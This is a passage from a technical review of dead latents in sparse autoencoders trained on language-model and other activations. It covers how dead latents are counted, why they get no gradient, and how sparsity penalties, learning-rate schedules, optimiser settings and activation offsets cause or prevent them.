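# Dead latents in sparse autoencoders: causes, prevention and revival

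## What a dead latent is and how it is counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one to break those activations into parts that people can understand. It has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than its input, and is trained so that only a few hidden units are non-zero at a time. Each hidden unit is called a latent, though many papers say "feature" or "neuron" instead. Ideally, a latent fires (its value rises above zero) whenever one particular concept is present in the input and stays at zero otherwise. A dead latent never fires. It takes up memory, uses computation at every training step, and does not help explain the larger network.

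Most of an autoencoder's latents can be dead. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the latents were dead when training ended.

### From activation to reconstruction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Partway through the network, each token has an activation, a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers that encodes what the model has computed about the text up to that point. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many SAE experiments, $d$ is 768. Single entries of this vector rarely represent anything recognisable. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which the model represents concepts as directions in the $d$-dimensional space and can represent more than $d$ concepts because the space has room for a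 great many nearly perpendicular directions.

The hidden layer is wide because a dictionary (the full set of latents) with only $d$ entries could not give every concept its own latent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) used dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small, 4 to 32 times the width of the activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used up to 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Width alone would achieve little, because reconstruction becomes trivial once enough latents can fire together, so the latents are informative only if the number that can fire at once is limited.

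For each latent $i$ in a dictionary of size $n$, the encoder computes a pre-activation $a_i$, and an activation function $g$ turns this into the latent's value $z_i$. The decoder then adds up the contributions of all the latents to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$a_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_i, \qquad z_i = g(a_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, v_i$$

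Here $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction, the pattern that it detects, and $v_i$ is its decoder direction, the vector that it writes into the output in proportion to $z_i$. The input bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and $b_i$ is a separate offset for each latent. Groups differ over the biases: Templeton and colleagues subtract nothing before encoding, while Gao and colleagues drop $b_i$ from the definition of their main version. Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce a loss, averaged over batches of tokens:

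$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on latents that fire, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Some versions omit this penalty. The average number of latents that fire per token is called L0.

The four commonly used activation functions each set a latent's value to either its pre-activation or zero.

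| Rule | Latent $i$ keeps its pre-activation if | What makes the code sparse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $a_i > 0$ | a penalty on the size of the latents' values |
| TopK | $a_i$ is among the $k$ largest on that token | the choice of $k$ |
| BatchTopK | $a_i$ is among the $Bk$ largest in a batch of $B$ tokens | the choice of $k$, now an average |
| JumpReLU | $a_i > \theta_i$, a threshold that training adjusts | a penalty on the number of latents that fire |

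The ReLU version is the oldest of these in work on language models. Its usual penalty is the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm), which also shrinks values that should be large. Training could lower this penalty without changing the output by making every $z_i$ smaller and every $v_i$ longer to compensate. To prevent this, some groups hold the decoder directions at length one, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each value by the length of its decoder direction before adding it to the penalty.

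TopK removes the need for a penalty, but it gives every token the same number of latents, regardless of how much there is to describe. BatchTopK lets the number vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, formally defines it as keeping exactly $Bk$ values in each batch of $B$ tokens, however they are distributed among the tokens. Bussmann and colleagues saw only one latent fire on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Because a latent's value depends on which other tokens are in the batch, they switch to a fixed threshold after training. They calculate it by taking the smallest positive value kept in each batch and averaging over many batches.

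JumpReLU has a built-in threshold for each latent. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced this form of it to SAEs because a ReLU latent can screen out weak false positives only by lowering its bias, which also makes it underestimate the feature's strength whenever the feature is present.

### Why a silent latent cannot repair itself

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Write $r = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses on one token. The reconstruction term of the loss is then $\lVert r \rVert^2$, and its gradient for the decoder direction of latent $i$ is

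$$\frac{\partial \lVert r \rVert^2}{\partial v_i} = -2\, z_i\, r$$

The encoder direction influences the loss only through $a_i$ and then $z_i$, so the chain rule gives a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial \lVert r \rVert^2}{\partial w_i} = \underbrace{-2\,(r \cdot v_i)}_{\text{loss to } z_i} \;\; \underbrace{g'(a_i)}_{z_i \text{ to } a_i} \;\; \underbrace{(x - b_{\text{pre}})}_{a_i \text{ to } w_i}$$

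For all four rules, the slope $g'(a_i)$ is 1 when the latent fires and 0 when it does not. When a latent does not fire, its decoder direction has no gradient because $z_i$ is zero, and its encoder direction and offset $b_i$ have none because $g'(a_i)$ is zero.

The factor $r \cdot v_i$ measures how well the latent's decoder direction matches what the reconstruction is missing. It may be large for a dead latent, but the zero in the middle of the product cancels it, so the latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error even when it could supply exactly what the autoencoder lacks. The sparsity penalty does not help, because it pushes down latents that fire and its gradient is also zero once it has silenced them.

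One firing is enough to break the spell, since training averages gradients over a batch and a single token contributes something to the average. A latent that misses every token in batch after batch gets nothing. (Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps a running average of past gradients, so the weights coast for a few steps after the last firing before they come to rest.)

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, call a latent "dead-by-ReLU" if its pre-activation is negative on every input, and "dead-by-TopK" if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest. A dead-by-TopK latent has zero gradient even when its pre-activation is positive, because a tiny change in its weights doesn't change the ranking, so its value stays at zero.

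JumpReLU can revive a latent whose pre-activation falls just short of its threshold $\theta_i$, because training can lower the threshold. The loss is flat with respect to the threshold almost everywhere, so the true gradient cannot train it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use an artificial gradient that is non-zero when the pre-activation lies within a small window around the threshold. In their experiments the window was 0.001 wide, on activations scaled to a standard size. The artificial gradient applies only to the threshold, and a latent whose pre-activations lie well below the window gets no more help than under ReLU.

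So a dead latent returns only if other parameters change. The input bias still receives gradient because it is also added directly to the output, and changes to it can shift the latent's pre-activations. Under TopK, the values of live latents can also shrink, which lowers the value a dead latent must exceed to be selected. Whether either happens within a practical training run depends on why the latent died.

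### The choice of a window

Strictly speaking, a dead latent is one that no input can make fire. Nobody can try every input, so for every published figure, researchers counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over some stated amount of data. Different groups have chosen very different amounts.

For language models, the most common threshold for calling a latent dead is 10 million tokens without firing. Templeton and colleagues applied it once, to a sample taken at the end of training. Gao and colleagues adopted their threshold but apply it throughout training, flagging a latent as soon as 10 million tokens have passed since it last fired. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead count a latent as dead if it fires less than once per 10 million tokens, measured on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That sample contains at most 10.24 million tokens, so a latent counts as dead if it fires once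 or not at all.

Simon and colleagues use much less data. They flag a latent during training after 256,000 examples without a firing, and they compute their reported dead fractions on 100,000 held-out examples. (An example is one activation vector; "token" would be a loose term because many of their models process proteins or images.) Conventions vary more in other fields. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses 5 million node embeddings, the weather model's counterpart to tokens. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) counts a latent as dead if it did not fire in the preceding epoch, one full pass through the training data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts it as dead if it never fires across the evaluation set. The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs*, a guide for users of a software library,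 has the shortest window, a single batch.

Some of these windows are more similar when measured in training steps. Gao and colleagues use batches of 131,072 tokens for most experiments, so their 10 million tokens take about 76 steps. Simon and colleagues use batches of 4,096 by default, so 256,000 examples take about 63 steps. A latent that doesn't fire during either window misses a similar number of weight updates, even though the first window contains 39 times as much data. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) defines the window in steps and tunes it, trying values from 256 to 8,192 and choosing 256. Steps are a sensible unit for deciding when to intervene in training, but the amount of data is what matters for deciding whether a latent can fire at all.

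Whether a latent is counted as dead also depends on the kind of data. A latent that responds to Arabic script will look dead on a corpus of English news, however long the corpus. Excluding special tokens can have the same effect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave out padding and the start and end markers of a sequence when they measure firing rates. This is reasonable, but a latent devoted to the start marker would then be counted as dead even though it fires once in every sequence. Counts can also disagree when the activation function changes between training and evaluation. Under BatchTopK, a latent's activation may occasionally rank in the top $Bk$ of a batch where the other activations are low, yet never exceed the fixed threshold that later replaces the rule, so the latent would be counted as alive in training but dead in evaluation. Finally, the weights change during a count taken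 in training, so a latent may die or revive partway through the window.

### How much silence proves

Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens in a row is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If a latent fires on average once per 10 million tokens and the window is 10 million tokens, $pN$ is 1, so the chance that the latent looks dead although it works is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The table gives this chance for other firing rates and for four of the window lengths above, taking 4,096 tokens as a typical batch.

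| Average firing rate | 4,096 tokens | 100,000 | 256,000 | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 66% | 0.005% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96% | 37% | 7.7% | about 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.6% | 90% | 77% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | over 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 37% |

The same formula puts a rough upper limit on the firing rate $p$ of a latent that stayed silent for $N$ tokens. The probability of that silence, $e^{-pN}$, is at least 5% only if $p$ is no more than about $3/N$. Silence over 100,000 tokens is therefore good evidence that a latent fires fewer than 3 times per 100,000 tokens, and silence over 10 million that it fires fewer than 3 times per 10 million, but neither shows that the rate is zero.

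The formula underestimates the probability that a latent stays silent, because firings in real text come in bursts. A latent for a rare disease may fire ten times in one article and then not again for a long while. If firings come in runs of $b$ tokens on average, the latent has $b$ times fewer separate chances to fire, and the probability of silence rises to roughly $e^{-pN/b}$. With runs of ten, a latent that fires on one token in a million has a 37% chance of looking dead over 10 million tokens, compared with 0.005% in the table.

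A window long enough for a small dictionary can be too short for a large one. If L0 latents out of $n$ fire per token, the average latent fires on a fraction L0$/n$ of tokens. The default autoencoder of Simon and colleagues has 8,192 latents with 64 firing at a time, so the average latent fires about 780 times in 100,000 examples. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, where Templeton and colleagues found fewer than 300 latents firing per token, the average latent would fire less than once in 100,000 tokens. Even if all of its latents worked and were equally active, at least 41% would look dead in a sample of that size.

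Simon and colleagues checked their own window and found that the dead fraction levels off by about 100,000 examples for language, vision and biology models. Their theory offers a reason, which is that many of the latents they study have pre-activations far below zero that vary across inputs roughly along a bell curve. By their calculation, the largest upward deviation among $N$ draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with $N$, from 3.7 standard deviations for 10,000 examples to 4.8 for a million. A latent that sits ten standard deviations too low to fire therefore counts as dead under any practical window. This argument is persuasive for deaths of that kind in dictionaries of that size, but we can conclude little from it about a dictionary of millions of latents, where many healthy ones rarely fire.

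Measuring the dead fraction at several window lengths can help distinguish dead latents from rarely active ones. If the fraction keeps falling as the window grows, some of the latents counted as dead do fire, but only rarely. The largest pre-activation that a silent latent reaches is a more direct clue because it shows how far the latent is from firing.

### Rare, always-on and uninterpretable latents

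There is no natural gap between rare latents and dead ones, at least in TopK autoencoders. Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens and found that the logarithm of the firing rate follows a single, roughly bell-shaped distribution, whereas some early replications of the method on ReLU autoencoders had found a separate cluster of very rare latents. The peak moves towards lower rates as the dictionary grows. A cutoff at one firing per 10 million tokens falls within the lower tail, and Gao and colleagues call that rate a minimum only "in some sense", because a latent that drops below it starts to receive an extra training signal meant for dead latents. Unlike a dead latent, a rare one still gets a gradient each time it fires, and it may be among the more useful ones, because specific concepts are rare in text. Treating a rare latent as dead does little harm if it only receives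 an extra gradient, but a procedure that overwrites the weights of supposedly dead latents destroys it.

Latents at the opposite extreme, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are usually called "dense". Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they made up under 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80. The terms are sometimes confused, as when *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* explains "dead" features as a condition in which "a small set of features activates for every example". Dense and dead latents do tend to occur together, especially under TopK, where latents that fire on everything use up the $k$ places and leave the others silent. But a dense latent receives gradient on a large share of tokens and can keep learning, which a dead one cannot.

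*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that dense latents may also reflect something in the model itself. Sun and colleagues removed the directions covered by one autoencoder's dense latents from a model's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder had hardly any dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect. Several dense latents track simple facts, such as a token's position in the sentence or paragraph. Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Both latents in a pair are alive, but explanations for the pairing differ. Gao and colleagues conjecture that the second latent is an optimisation failure that cancels spurious firings of the first. Sun and colleagues interpret the pair as the way an autoencoder whose latents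 cannot go negative represents both halves of a single line.

An uninterpretable latent fires, but without any pattern that people can name. Many latents are like this. Gao and colleagues concede that a large fraction of the firings they sampled at random, especially for GPT-4, do not yet reflect a single clear concept. Such latents still receive gradient and contribute to the reconstruction, and the lack of an explanation may be due to the method of inspection. Sun and colleagues describe a group of dense latents that make little sense if one looks only at the tokens on which they fire. When they removed the direction of one of these latents from the model's activations, the model's confidence in its next-word predictions changed far more than when they did the same for randomly chosen latents. A dead latent cannot be studied in either way, because on the data at hand it has no firings to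 read and makes no contribution to remove.

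## Deaths during training: sparsity pressure, learning rate and schedules

When a model's activations are centred on zero, a ReLU latent with a random encoder direction fires on about half of all tokens at the first training step, so if it is dead at the end, it must have died during training. The usual cause is the sparsity penalty, often combined with update steps that are too large.

### How a penalty silences a latent

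Take a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length one. On a token where latent $i$ fires, the gradient of the loss for its pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i} = \lambda - 2\,(r \cdot v_i)$$

Training moves the pre-activation against this gradient, so the penalty lowers it with constant strength $\lambda$, while the reconstruction error raises it with strength $2(r \cdot v_i)$. This upward push is large only if the decoder direction points towards something the reconstruction misses. Decoder directions start out random, and a random direction in a space of several hundred dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any given vector, so the upward push is weak at first.

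Suppose a latent fires on three tokens in a batch of ten, with pre-activations of 0.29, 0.20 and 0.10. The penalty weight is 1 and the upward push on each of these tokens is 0.4, so the net downward push is 0.6. For simplicity, assume that only the offset $b_i$ changes, by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, and that every batch contains the same kinds of token. The first update lowers each of the three pre-activations by $0.5 \times 3 \times 0.6 / 10 = 0.09$.

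| Update | Tokens on which it fires | Pre-activations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.20, 0.11, 0.01 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.11, 0.02, −0.08 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05, −0.04, −0.14 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02, −0.07, −0.17 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.01, −0.10, −0.20 |

After the fifth update, the latent no longer fires on any input and its gradient is zero. In a real run, the encoder direction also moves away from the inputs on which the latent fired, which speeds up the decline.

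The latent could have survived if its decoder direction had turned towards the reconstruction error quickly enough for the upward push to exceed 1. But the decoder's gradient is proportional to the latent's value $z_i$, so as the penalty shrinks that value, the decoder learns more slowly and the latent becomes less likely to survive.

A larger learning rate can kill the latent in a single update. With a rate of 2 instead of 0.5, the first update lowers the pre-activations by 0.36, to −0.07, −0.16 and −0.26, all below zero. Overshoot can also kill a useful latent. Suppose the upward push averages 1.2, comfortably above the penalty, but is only 0.4 in one batch. If the steps are small, that batch lowers the pre-activations slightly and later batches raise them again. A large step stops the latent from activating at all, and later batches cannot revive it.

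### What the optimiser adds

The plain gradient descent in the example slows down as the latent fires less often. Adam does not slow down in the same way, because it divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical recent size. Adam's first step moves every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient.

How much this matters depends on the scale of the weights. The April 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, gives a training recipe with a default learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and activations scaled to an average length of $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry of $x$ is about 1 in size. If $d$ is 768, the absolute values of the entries add up to roughly 600, and one full-size step can shift a pre-activation by up to $600 \times 5 \times 10^{-5} = 0.03$. With the recipe's suggested length for the initial encoder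 directions, typical pre-activations start near 0.1. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the shift could reach 0.6, six times the typical starting pre-activation, and a latent could stop activating after a single step.

Adam keeps moving a latent after it last fires, by a distance that depends on $\beta_1$, the fraction of the average gradient that Adam keeps at each step. A latent that had been moving steadily downwards continues for the equivalent of about $\beta_1/(1-\beta_1)$ full-size steps, which is 9 for the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and about 100 for $\beta_1 = 0.99$.

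This may explain some conflicting reports about $\beta_1$. Senthooran Rajamanoharan compared $\beta_1 = 0$ with 0.99 in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) and found that zero typically gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and never a worse one. Gao and colleagues used 0.9 and saw no major benefit from tuning it. Anthropic recommended a change to $\beta_1$ in February 2024 but dropped the advice a month later. The March edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) explains that other changes and bug fixes had by then made several earlier improvements redundant. None of these comparisons counted dead latents, but Anthropic's reversal suggests that a training trick may work only with the settings used to test it.

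A rarely firing latent is at risk for another reason. During a long silence both of Adam's averages fade almost to nothing, including the one that it divides by. When the latent finally fires, its first step is about

$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}} = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.001}} \approx 3.2$$

times the learning rate, where $\beta_2 = 0.999$ is the corresponding fraction for the average squared gradient. With the coasting that follows, a single firing moves the weights by about 32 learning rates in total. If the penalty outweighs the upward push on that one token, the latent may not fire again for a very long time. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes outsized updates of this kind as "stale momentum", calls them a root cause of dead latents, and avoids them with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a latent only when it fires.

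### Losing every contest, or falling below the threshold

TopK has no sparsity penalty, but a latent can still stop firing because other latents improve. Suppose $k = 2$ and three latents have pre-activations of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55 on some kind of token. Only the first two get a gradient. If each update raises them by 0.05, then after four updates the second is at 0.80 and the third is still at 0.55, so the gap between them has grown from 0.05 to 0.25. The third latent may still be in the top two on other tokens, but a few bad updates can let another latent replace it there, and that latent then starts to improve. Once the third latent is no longer in the top two on any token, it is dead-by-TopK, however often its pre-activation is positive.

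A smaller $k$ lets fewer latents activate on each input, so it should leave more of them dead. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* tests this directly on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The table gives the percentage of dead latents in dictionaries of 32,768 latents, for the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to) and for one attention layer's output.

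| Activations | 32 firing per token | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, residual stream | 6.69% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 45.70% | 7.96% | 0.12% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 79.86% | 54.68% | 25.61% |

At layer 15 of the residual stream, raising the number of active latents per token from 32 to 128 nearly eliminates dead latents. It is unlikely that the dead latents at 32 are just rarely firing ones miscounted as dead, since the average latent would still fire about once in a thousand tokens. Sparsity is evidently not the whole explanation, however, because layer 23 has hardly any dead latents at any setting, and the attention output still has many at 128.

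*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* found a similar pattern over time in autoencoders trained with an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a gradient. Those with a low $k$ took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some of the sparsest never revived all of them.

Under JumpReLU, the sparsity penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each latent that fires, whatever its value. If a latent with value $z$ supplies exactly what the reconstruction is missing along that latent's direction, removing it would raise the squared error by $z^2$ and lower the penalty by $\lambda$. Firing therefore reduces the loss only if $z$ is greater than $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so training pushes the threshold towards $\sqrt{\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.06, the threshold rises to about 0.24, and a latent whose pre-activation never exceeds 0.20 stops firing even though its contribution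 to the reconstruction was correct.

With the narrow window used by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the threshold stops receiving any gradient from this latent soon after it rises above the latent's highest pre-activation. Anthropic's later recipe, in the January 2025 *Circuits Updates*, uses a window 2 units wide instead of 0.001, though on activations scaled differently. It also lets the artificial gradient reach the encoder as well as the threshold, so a latent up to 1 unit below its threshold can still learn.

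### Anthropic's note on dying features

The most direct account of how sparsity pressure kills latents is "Dying Features in Dictionary Learning", a short note by Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan in the February 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. It addresses an unexplained result from *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on autoencoders for a one-layer language model. In very wide autoencoders, most latents fell into a cluster that fired extremely rarely and showed no recognisable pattern.

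In a replication of the work, Neel Nanda found that the encoder directions of the cluster's latents were almost parallel to one another. Training again from a different random seed gave the same shared direction. The decoder directions looked random. Nanda found no obvious meaning in the text that made the latents fire, in sparsity or in the model's vocabulary.

Templeton, Batson and Henighan looked at which of the language model's neurons the shared direction involved. These autoencoders took neuron values as input, so each encoder weight belongs to one neuron. The rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Nearly every other latent gave those neurons similar weights, but also had large weights on other neurons, where the rare latents had almost none.

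They hypothesize that the rare latents never found a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a latent fired, the gradient pushed its value down, which over time drove its weights on most neurons towards zero. The weights on weakly active neurons did not shrink to zero because of the input bias. After the encoder subtracts this bias, a neuron that is nearly always close to zero becomes an almost constant input $c_j$. Training lowers the latent's value by moving that neuron's weight in the direction opposite to $c_j$, which lowers the pre-activation on every token by an amount proportional to $c_j^2$. These weights therefore act as a second negative offset alongside $b_i$. The constants $c_j$ are the same for every latent and depend mainly on the data, so all the dying latents drift the same way whatever the random seed. No similar effect acts on the decoder directions, which stay random.

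The shared direction is therefore a by-product of the features dying. The note attributes the whole cluster to the L1 penalty "killing off features before they find a useful direction".

The account fits both of Nanda's observations, including the random decoders, which would be hard to explain by some hidden concept. The note also reports that experiments on larger models confirmed some of its implications. But it calls the central claim a hypothesis, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. A stronger test would follow individual latents through training. If the account is right, the rare latents should become steadily rarer without settling at a stable rate, because each firing pushes them closer to never firing and the pushes come less and less often. Anthropic's 2023 work gives some support for this, since it found that longer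 training killed more of the cluster.

### Introducing the penalty gradually

If latents die because the penalty acts before their decoder directions are useful, the natural remedy is to start with a weak penalty. The April 2024 recipe increases $\lambda$ linearly from 0 to its final value (5 by default) over the first 5% of training steps, or 10,000 of the default 200,000.

As a rough estimate from the scale of the activations, the upward push $2(r \cdot v_i)$ for a random decoder direction of length one is typically about 2 or less at the start, when the autoencoder reconstructs almost nothing. A penalty of 5 would outweigh it from the first step. Under the gradual schedule, the penalty doesn't reach 2 until step 4,000, so the decoder direction has several thousand updates in which to become useful.

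Anthropic reports that less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, counting a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million samples. The recipe worked without resampling (replacing the weights of dead latents during training) and for dictionaries of up to several million latents. The earlier setup had often produced many dead latents at large sizes.

The gradual penalty was only one of several changes, however. Anthropic also changed the initialization and began clipping large gradients. It stopped holding decoder directions at length one and instead included their length in the penalty, which it considered the most important change. Tom Conerly and his co-authors say they had not tested every decision separately. Their aim was a lower loss, and dead latents were secondary.

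OpenAI's results support the package of changes but don't separate their effects. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders as baselines for their TopK method. On GPT-2 small, they resampled dead latents four times during training. On GPT-4, they replaced resampling with a sparsity penalty that rose over the first 5% of training, while also adopting Anthropic's new form of the penalty. They say the baselines generally had few dead latents, about as many as their TopK autoencoders or fewer.

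The form of the penalty may matter more than its timing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated autoencoders, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. These needed resampling to train effectively with the ordinary L1 penalty, but not with a version that takes decoder length into account. So the rising penalty and its new form are both plausible reasons for the low number of dead latents in the April recipe.

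Later recipes differ in how long they raise the sparsity weight. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, raises it over the first 10,000 steps, as many as in Anthropic's default setup. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and Anthropic's January 2025 recipe raise it throughout training. The January recipe also lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of steps, so the penalty climbs from 80% to 100% of its full strength while the updates shrink. This should make overshoot less likely, but Anthropic credits two other parts of the recipe with keeping latents alive: an initial offset that makes roughly 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start, and a small extra loss that pushes up latents that don't fire.

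### Warming up the learning rate

Learning-rate warm-up starts training with small steps and increases them over the first few hundred or thousand updates. It is meant to reduce overshoot early in training, when Adam would otherwise take full-size steps and few decoder directions are useful yet.

Deaths seem to cluster early. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues tracked the number of dead latents in a dictionary of 2 million on GPT-2 small. In the runs with protective measures, the number spiked early and then generally fell. They did not use warm-up by default, so the spike is consistent with large first steps killing latents, but they didn't report whether warm-up removes it.

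The most informative comparison comes from informal experiments on a one-layer language model, which ranked five ingredients of autoencoder training. A wide dictionary ranked first, resampling second, and a learning rate schedule third. The schedule started at a tenth of the normal learning rate, rose to normal over 1,000 steps, and repeated this dip and rise after each resampling. The learning rate itself ranked fourth. Shuffling the training data ranked last, and three runs without it did better.

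The third result covers learning-rate warm-up both at the start of training and after a disturbance such as resampling. Re-warming makes sense for the same reason as the initial warm-up. Resampled latents have new weights and no useful gradient history, so full-size steps could silence them again before they settle. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, runs with warm-up at both points recovered noticeably more of the language model's performance when the autoencoder's output replaced the original activations. The improvement was smaller than the gain from resampling.

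These experiments are weak evidence about dead latents. The ranking used sparsity and recovered performance, not a count of dead latents, and the comparison switched the initial warm-up and the re-warming on and off together, so their effects can't be separated. The runs were also short, mostly around 245 million tokens. Latents died more slowly at lower learning rates, which is consistent with the overshoot account, but those runs seemed to settle at a higher L0 without recovering more performance. Those runs had also stopped early, so the experimenter doubted the result. In another informal report, on TopK autoencoders stacked in layers for a very small model, a slightly lower learning rate cut the dead fraction to around 3% with no loss of performance.

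### Decaying the rate at the end

Many recipes also reduce the learning rate towards the end of training. The evidence for this looks contradictory even within a single paper. Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules and found that none consistently reduced the number of tokens needed to converge, so they kept the rate constant. Yet they also report, anecdotally, that the number of dead latents fell when they decayed the learning rate of an autoencoder already in training.

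The two observations are compatible, because they concern different outcomes and probably different learning rates. The first is about how quickly reconstruction error stops improving. The second is about dead latents in autoencoders trained to reach the lowest error for a given compute budget, where the best learning rate is about four times the best rate for training to convergence. A run at the higher rate overshoots more, so lowering the rate reduces its overshoot by more.

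The count could only decrease if dead latents were coming back, and a lower learning rate doesn't give a dead latent any gradient. The revivals probably come from the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues add to their TopK autoencoders. The count then depends on both deaths and revivals, and it drops if smaller steps reduce deaths more than they reduce revivals. In an autoencoder with no means of revival, learning rate decay could do little more than prevent new deaths. This is a reasonable interpretation of an anecdote, but Gao and colleagues give no figures that would test it.

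Learning rate decay is not essential if something else keeps latents alive. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) warmed up the rate over 1,000 steps and then held it constant, whereas the software library it followed decays the rate. At the recorded checkpoints, no run had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384. These runs also used an auxiliary loss, which is probably the main reason so few latents were dead. But the weather-model autoencoders also combined an auxiliary loss with a fixed rate, and in the sparsest of them some dead latents stayed dead to the end of training.

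### The missing comparison

Published schedules vary widely. A dash means that the source describes no such step.

| Recipe | Learning rate at the start | Learning rate at the end | Sparsity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | – | falls to zero over the last 20% | rises over the first 5% |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | – | falls to zero over the last 20% | rises throughout |
| *Gemma Scope* | rises from a tenth over 1,000 steps | – | rises over 10,000 steps |
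| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* | rises from zero over 500 steps | falls to zero along a cosine curve | rises throughout |
| Gao and colleagues, TopK | constant | constant | none |
| *SynthSAEBench*, BatchTopK | – | falls to zero over the last third | none |

Choosing between them on the evidence would require an experiment that changes only one schedule and counts dead latents over a stated window. Nobody appears to have published one in 2025 or 2026.

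The nearest thing is a side experiment in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, whose main subject is initializing autoencoders inside the part of the space that the activations occupy. The experiment compared two JumpReLU setups, one sparse from early in training and one that started with many latents firing and became sparse gradually. The initialization helped in the first setup but made little difference in the second. It also failed for TopK autoencoders that started with a large $k$ and reduced it. The paper attributes this to latents' directions drifting out of the occupied region when around $d/2$ latents fire per token for a long time before sparsity sets in. The two JumpReLU setups differed in their initial offsets as well as their penalty schedules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the schedule. But it suggests that increasing sparsity slowly, which protects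 latents from the penalty, can also undo the benefit of a careful initialization.

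## Latents dead from the start: the offset of the mean activation

Sparsity pressure and large update steps kill some latents during training, but others are dead before the first update because the mean of the model's activations is far from zero. Simon and colleagues give the most complete account of these early deaths, covering models of language, images, proteins and DNA.

Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders with the same architecture, hyperparameters and auxiliary losses on different models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules they bind to. In a summary for general readers, Simon and colleagues say that 50% to 95% of latents go unused in many biology and vision networks.

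In ESM3, a language model for proteins, the fraction of dead latents ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones, with the same autoencoder settings throughout. The difference had to come from the activations of each layer, so the kind of data a model processes can't be the whole explanation.

### A constant shift and a varying signal

In the layers with the most dead latents, a few dimensions of the activation have large values that hardly change between inputs. Simon and colleagues call these dimension-level outliers, to distinguish them from the better-known outliers that appear only on particular tokens.

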